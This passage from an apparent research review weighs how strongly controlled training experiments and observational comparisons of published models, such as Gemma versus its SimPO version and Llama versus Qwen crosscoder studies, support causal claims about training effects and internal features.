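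For each algorithm, Shah and colleagues train networks on many random subsets of the data. For each test image, they then fit a linear formula that predicts a network's output from which images it was trained on. This gives a list of numbers θ, one per training image, that measure how much each image affects the prediction. The lists can be compared directly because each position refers to the same training image under both algorithms, so the method doesn't require matching neurons or directions between networks.

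Next, they scale each list to length 1 and remove from the first algorithm's list the part that it shares with the second's:

θ₁ − (θ₁·θ₂)θ₂

Suppose the training set has only two images, a spider on a plain background and a spider on a web. If θ₂ is (1, 0) and θ₁ is (0.6, 0.8), the remainder is (0, 0.8). Only the first algorithm relies on the image with the web. Shah and colleagues look for patterns in these remainders across the whole test set and collect the test images that show each pattern most strongly. A person then guesses what each set of images has in common, and the researchers test the guess by adding that feature to other images.

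In one comparison, some networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images and others on the originals. Adding a spider's web to random images raised average confidence in the label "spider" by 15% in the first group and 1% in the second. In another comparison, a yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% for networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4% for networks already trained on a large image collection. In a third, which varied the learning rate, a pattern resembling windows raised confidence in "truck" by 7% with a smaller rate and 2% with a larger one.

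These results are averages over many networks, so they support claims about the learning algorithms rather than about one pair of networks. The final test also does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the training data. But it shows only that the algorithms produce networks with different sensitivities. It does not identify the internal mechanism, and two networks could respond equally strongly to a web for different reasons.

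### Small models and fine-tuning as substitutes

All these designs need many training runs, which are feasible only for fairly small models or short training. König and colleagues call the scaled-down versions *proxies*. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, which is a problem of external validity. When fine-tuning replaces pre-training, the experiment may also not measure the effect of pre-training, which is a problem of construct validity.

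Small models can predict some outcomes in larger models very well. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But most such predictions concern the loss, which changes smoothly with size. Several studies also found that the predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, and an experiment on data changes that mix. Small models can't be used to study a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. Similarly, if confessions produce no internal feature in a model with 100 million parameters, the model may be too small to form one.

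More runs of the small model cannot solve this problem, since they only make the estimate for that size more precise. König and colleagues stress that researchers must check predictions across sizes with experiments on larger models. A developer might run ten pairs at a small size, a few at a medium size and one at a large size. If the effect changes steadily between the first two sizes, the developer can use the large pair to test whether the trend continues, though a modest discrepancy could still be due to chance.

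With fine-tuning, the developer can use the full-sized model, but the model trains on the confessions after it has learned almost everything else, perhaps including features for errors and apologies. If the confessions were scattered through pre-training, the model would train on them while those features were still forming, but it might forget the earliest confessions.

As a compromise, some researchers take a partly trained model and continue its original training with the data added. This is closer to full pre-training than fine-tuning is, but it misses any effect the data would have had earlier. The developer can compare all three methods on a small model, where full pre-training is affordable. If fine-tuning creates the confession feature in that model but pre-training on the same dialogues does not, fine-tuning is a poor substitute at that size, and the developer has little reason to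 trust it at a larger one.

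## Comparisons of published models trained by others

Most comparisons of large models are *observational*. Researchers take models that other people trained and published, and look for relations between the developers' choices and the resulting models. They work this way because no outside researcher can train a leading commercial model ten times with confession dialogues and ten times without. A single run takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, and even the developer can usually afford only one.

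König and colleagues describe how little data is available for such comparisons. Few large runs exist, and information about them is scattered across leaderboards and technical reports. Companies that sell access to their models often keep even the parameter count secret, and those that publish the weights often leave out the mix of training data. That mix alone can have thousands of components, far more than the number of documented runs, so many different explanations would fit the same models equally well. Researchers therefore usually ignore most of the training recipe and assume a simple relation between the few variables they keep and the outcome.

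### Exchangeability and the date of release

Even a perfectly measured relation is causal only if *exchangeability* holds. With A for the treatment that a model actually received and Y(a) for the outcome it would have had under treatment a, the condition is

Y(a) ⊥ A for every a

where ⊥ stands for statistical independence. For models trained with and without confession dialogues, this means that the two groups would have admitted mistakes equally often, on average, if every developer had used the dialogues, and also if none had.

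König and colleagues' main example of how this can fail is the date of release. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score, and it is tempting to credit their newer architectures. But developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks. The date influences both the architecture and the data, so the two change together. With invented numbers, the average scores of twenty models might be:

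| | Little benchmark-like data | Much benchmark-like data | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older architecture | 50 (8 models) | 65 (2 models) | 53 |
| Newer architecture | 50 (2 models) | 65 (8 models) | 62 |

The newer architecture makes no difference within either column, yet it appears to add 9 points. Similarly, an internal feature for recognising exam questions might be common in newer architectures only because their training data contained more exam questions.

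Comparing within columns removes the bias, but the researcher has to know which column each model belongs in, and developers often don't disclose that. The comparison also requires *positivity*: both architectures must occur in each column. If every newer model had trained on benchmark-like data, no calculation could separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the data.

Researchers can work around missing information by giving every model the same extra training. König and colleagues describe how Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt fine-tuned all the models in their sample on data relevant to the test. This method is powerful, but it measures how well a model adapts to the test rather than what its original training taught it.

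Comparisons can also mislead because developers choose which models and scores to publish. Some companies privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. If ten variants are equally good and chance moves their scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points above average. Selection can also hide an effect. If developers release only models that often admit mistakes, a released model trained without confession dialogues must have reached that standard in some other way, so the dialogues may seem to have no effect among released models.

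### Gemma before and after SimPO

Comparing closely related models avoids most of these confounders. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compares Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, with a version trained further using SimPO. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable than the other by a set margin. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, SimPO raised the model's rating from 1208 to 1228. After the site's correction for style, the overall gain fell from 20 points to 15, and a 10-point gain in mathematics became a 12-point loss.

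To explain the gains, Boughorbel and colleagues trained a crosscoder on layer 20 of both models. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. They found no latents specific to either model, and suggest that SimPO works within a narrow range of behaviour and adds no fundamentally new representations. They then trained two more crosscoders to compare the original pre-trained Gemma with each model separately, and found 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, described each latent from the texts that activated it most and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories.

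Boughorbel and colleagues report that SimPO increased safety mechanisms by 32.8% and instruction following by 151.7%, and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5%. These figures compare each category's share of the latents. The paper gives only percentages, but the following counts reproduce them:

| Category | Instruction-tuned model | SimPO model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 | +32.8% |
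| Linguistic capabilities | 7 of 112 | 8 of 89 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 of 112 | 4 of 89 | +151.7% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 | −68.5% |

The 32.8% increase in the share of safety mechanisms comes from one extra latent and a smaller total. The smaller total accounts for most of it, since 18 latents out of 89 would already have been an increase of 25.8%. The two shares differ by 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.5 if the latents are treated as a random sample. The two crosscoders were also trained separately, so their seeds alone could account for a difference of a few latents, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The number of latents also does not measure how strongly a model relies on them.

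The changes in latents are also a poor match for the changes in performance. Instruction following had the largest reported increase in latents but the second-smallest rating gain of the ten categories listed. The share of latents for writing code fell by 28%, while the coding rating rose by 19 points, or 6 after the correction for style.

Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of Gemma trained with DPO, an older method that also learns from preferred and rejected answers. In five of the seven broad classes, the share of latents moved in the opposite direction from SimPO, and the share for safety fell by 9%. Yet *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, by Meng, Xia and Chen, lists almost the same improvement for both methods on Arena-Hard, an automated test with difficult requests. The score rose from 40.8 to 58.9 with DPO and to 59.1 with SimPO. This doesn't refute the explanation,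 because two methods can improve a model in different ways. But if opposite changes in the latents accompany the same gain, the changes explain little of it.

The choice of models could support a claim about training, because the SimPO model started as a copy of the instruction-tuned one. But the measurements are too weak to identify an internal difference produced by the SimPO training run. Boughorbel and colleagues did not intervene on any latent, so the claims about mechanism and mediation are untested. They acknowledge that they cannot establish a causal link between the latents and performance, although in their abstract they write of attributing performance gaps to "concrete mechanistic capabilities".

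The original experiment would take little compute to repeat, which is unusual for a published model. Meng and colleagues name the training data, refer readers to the training script for the settings, and say the run took about 100 minutes on eight graphics processors. Ten runs with different seeds would take about 17 hours on the same machine.

### Llama and Qwen

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares two pairs of models that have far less in common. One pair is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The other is GPT-OSS-20B, from OpenAI, and a smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

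Models from different developers divide text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single unit, while another may split it into "198" and "9". The method therefore finds the shortest stretches of text that match and compares the activations at the end of each. The crosscoder reserves 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model, and the two models share the other 90%. In tests on artificial data with known features, this *dedicated feature crosscoder* found more of the features unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives.

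One latent reserved for Qwen concerns topics that are politically sensitive in China. Qwen normally declines to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers added the latent's direction to its activations, Qwen produced something like government propaganda, and when they subtracted the direction, Qwen answered more truthfully. A latent reserved for Llama made Llama assert American superiority. The researchers steered with each latent on 30 prompts and had another language model rate the answers. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

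In GPT-OSS, the method found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to quote.

These experiments are good evidence for claims about mechanisms within each model, but weaker evidence that the latents account for the difference between the models. The researchers steered the China-related latent at up to four times its highest observed activity in ordinary text. Switching the latent off in Qwen would show how much of the gap between Qwen's answers and Llama's depends on the latent's usual activity.

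It is more doubtful that only one model has the feature. The crosscoder fills its reserved latents even if the models don't have that many real differences. The latents reserved for one model included some for hiking trails and for Django, a tool for building websites. Both models also had reserved latents for hacking, violence and sexual content, although they refuse such requests in similar ways. According to the study, most of the reserved latents do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour.

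To check independently whether latents were exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's direction, and steered both models. A language model then scored how differently they behaved, from 1 to 5. The political latents scored 5, as did latents for hiking trails and Django. A high score can mean that the second model lacks the feature or that the translation failed.

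The published formula gives one reason why translation might fail. It turns a direction d into Wd + b, where b is the constant that the map adds to every activation. But if the map sends h to Wh + b, then adding d to h changes the result by

W(h + d) + b − (Wh + b) = Wd

The constant cancels, so a translated direction should not include it. Including it pushes the second model the same way for every feature. In three of the five published examples, steered Qwen drifted into repetitive text about "the user", although the latents concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. The constant may be the cause, though strong steering alone can also produce repetitive text.

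The China-related latent is the most robust result. It appeared with all three crosscoder seeds at the main setting, and also with smaller reserved sections. The latent for American superiority appeared with two of the three seeds. But repeating the crosscoder's training shows only how reliably the method finds a feature in these two models. It does not show how a new training run of Qwen would turn out.

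The comparison does not support a training claim, and the researchers explicitly make none. Qwen's behaviour might come from Chinese-language text in its original training, later training on approved answers, the removal of certain documents, or text written by another model. Llama differs from Qwen in all these respects and in architecture, so comparing the two cannot show which difference caused the behaviour. Because a mediation claim depends on a training claim, the comparison does not support a mediation claim either.

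### Why agreement can be weak evidence

The DeepSeek model had a similar China-related latent, which the study presents as a replication in a separate model. But DeepSeek says it made this model by training Qwen3 8B Base on chains of reasoning from its larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. Qwen3-8B comes from the same base, so both models may have inherited the latent from it. Finding the latent in both is therefore much weaker evidence of a general pattern than finding it in two models with separate origins.

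Training one model on another's outputs is common. *Qwen3.8 27B Opus Distill FP8* describes a Qwen model fine-tuned on 14,250 examples from a dataset named "opus-reasoning-distill", which apparently contains reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. If this model and Claude shared a reasoning feature, the copied text would be an obvious explanation. Copying can also be unintentional, because text written by chatbots is widespread on the web. In one of the steering examples, Qwen called itself a language model "trained by OpenAI".

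Ordinary shared data has a similar effect. Developers draw on many of the same web pages, books and code collections, so a feature found in ten models may reflect a peculiarity of that text rather than something necessary for language models in general. This complicates any argument based on agreement between models, including the one for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

The loss of evidence can be large. If every pair of n models has outcomes with correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

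n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. No one knows the right value of ρ for most features, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Copying can also distort an estimated effect. Causal methods usually assume *no interference*, meaning that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Suppose that training on confession dialogues raises one company's model from 10 admissions to 60, and a second company trains its own model on the first model's answers. The second model counts as untreated because it never trained on the dialogues, but training on those answers leads it to make 45 admissions instead of 10. Comparing the two models gives an effect of 15, when the true effect on the first model was 50.

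### Getting more from published models

Some developers publish the training recipe for their model families, which removes much of the uncertainty. Pythia and OLMo are the best-known examples, and the Marin project also documents its training openly. With this information, researchers can check whether two models differ in only one part of the recipe, and can often search the training data for the text that a feature responds to.

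Pythia also includes several seeds and many checkpoints, so Trott could follow attention heads through 16 stages of training without training any models. Checkpoints can also show whether a feature appeared before or after the behaviour it supposedly causes. If the behaviour came first, the feature cannot have caused the behaviour to first appear.

Several pairs of models that share one difference give better evidence of its effect than a single pair. A researcher might compare the base and chat versions of six model families and find that a certain feature is stronger in the chat version every time. If chat training had no effect and the pairs were independent, all six would agree in one direction or the other only about 3% of the time. A quirk of one family is unlikely to explain the pattern, but anything all the chat versions have in common still could, such as longer answers or training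 on the same public dialogues.

Pooling families also changes what the estimate means. If Π stands for the collection of recipes in the sample, the result is an average over them:

τ̄(a, y; Π) = average of τ(a, y; ψ) over the recipes ψ in Π

König and colleagues point out that the average effect may differ from the effect for any particular recipe. For example, a change that adds 20 admissions in half the families and removes 20 in the other half has an average effect of zero. The collection is also rarely a representative sample. Trott asks what a representative sample of language models would be, and compares the problem to psychology's long reliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

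Researchers can guard against explanations made up after the fact by testing a prediction on a pair of models they did not use to form it. For example, someone who had studied the SimPO model might have predicted that training on preferred answers generally increases the share of safety latents. The DPO model would have counted against that prediction. Researchers should specify the layer, the measure and the direction of change before anyone examines the new pair. If the claim is meant to be general, the new pair should not share a base model or training data with the old one.

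Despite these weaknesses, observational comparisons provide evidence that controlled experiments cannot about models at the size people use, including behaviours that small models don't show. They also take little compute. For each pair in the cross-family study, recording the activations took about a day on three graphics processors, and training each crosscoder took another day on one. When the question concerns only a few ingredients, pooling many developers' models can give a more precise estimate than a handful of new training runs.

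These comparisons are especially useful for finding questions that no one had thought to ask. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences between Llama and Qwen, but they had not known about the copyright refusals in GPT-OSS. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a similar search that uses only the models' answers. An AI agent questions two models for up to ten turns, then either reports a difference it has tested or reports that it found none. In 50 runs on each of several pairs, the agents found differences that were confirmed in spot checks.

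A developer could test whether training on copyright refusals produces a feature like the one found in GPT-OSS by fine-tuning copies of a small open model on dialogues with and without such refusals, using several seeds for each. If only the copies trained on refusals developed a similar feature, such training would become a more plausible explanation for the one in GPT-OSS, though OpenAI may have produced it in some other way.
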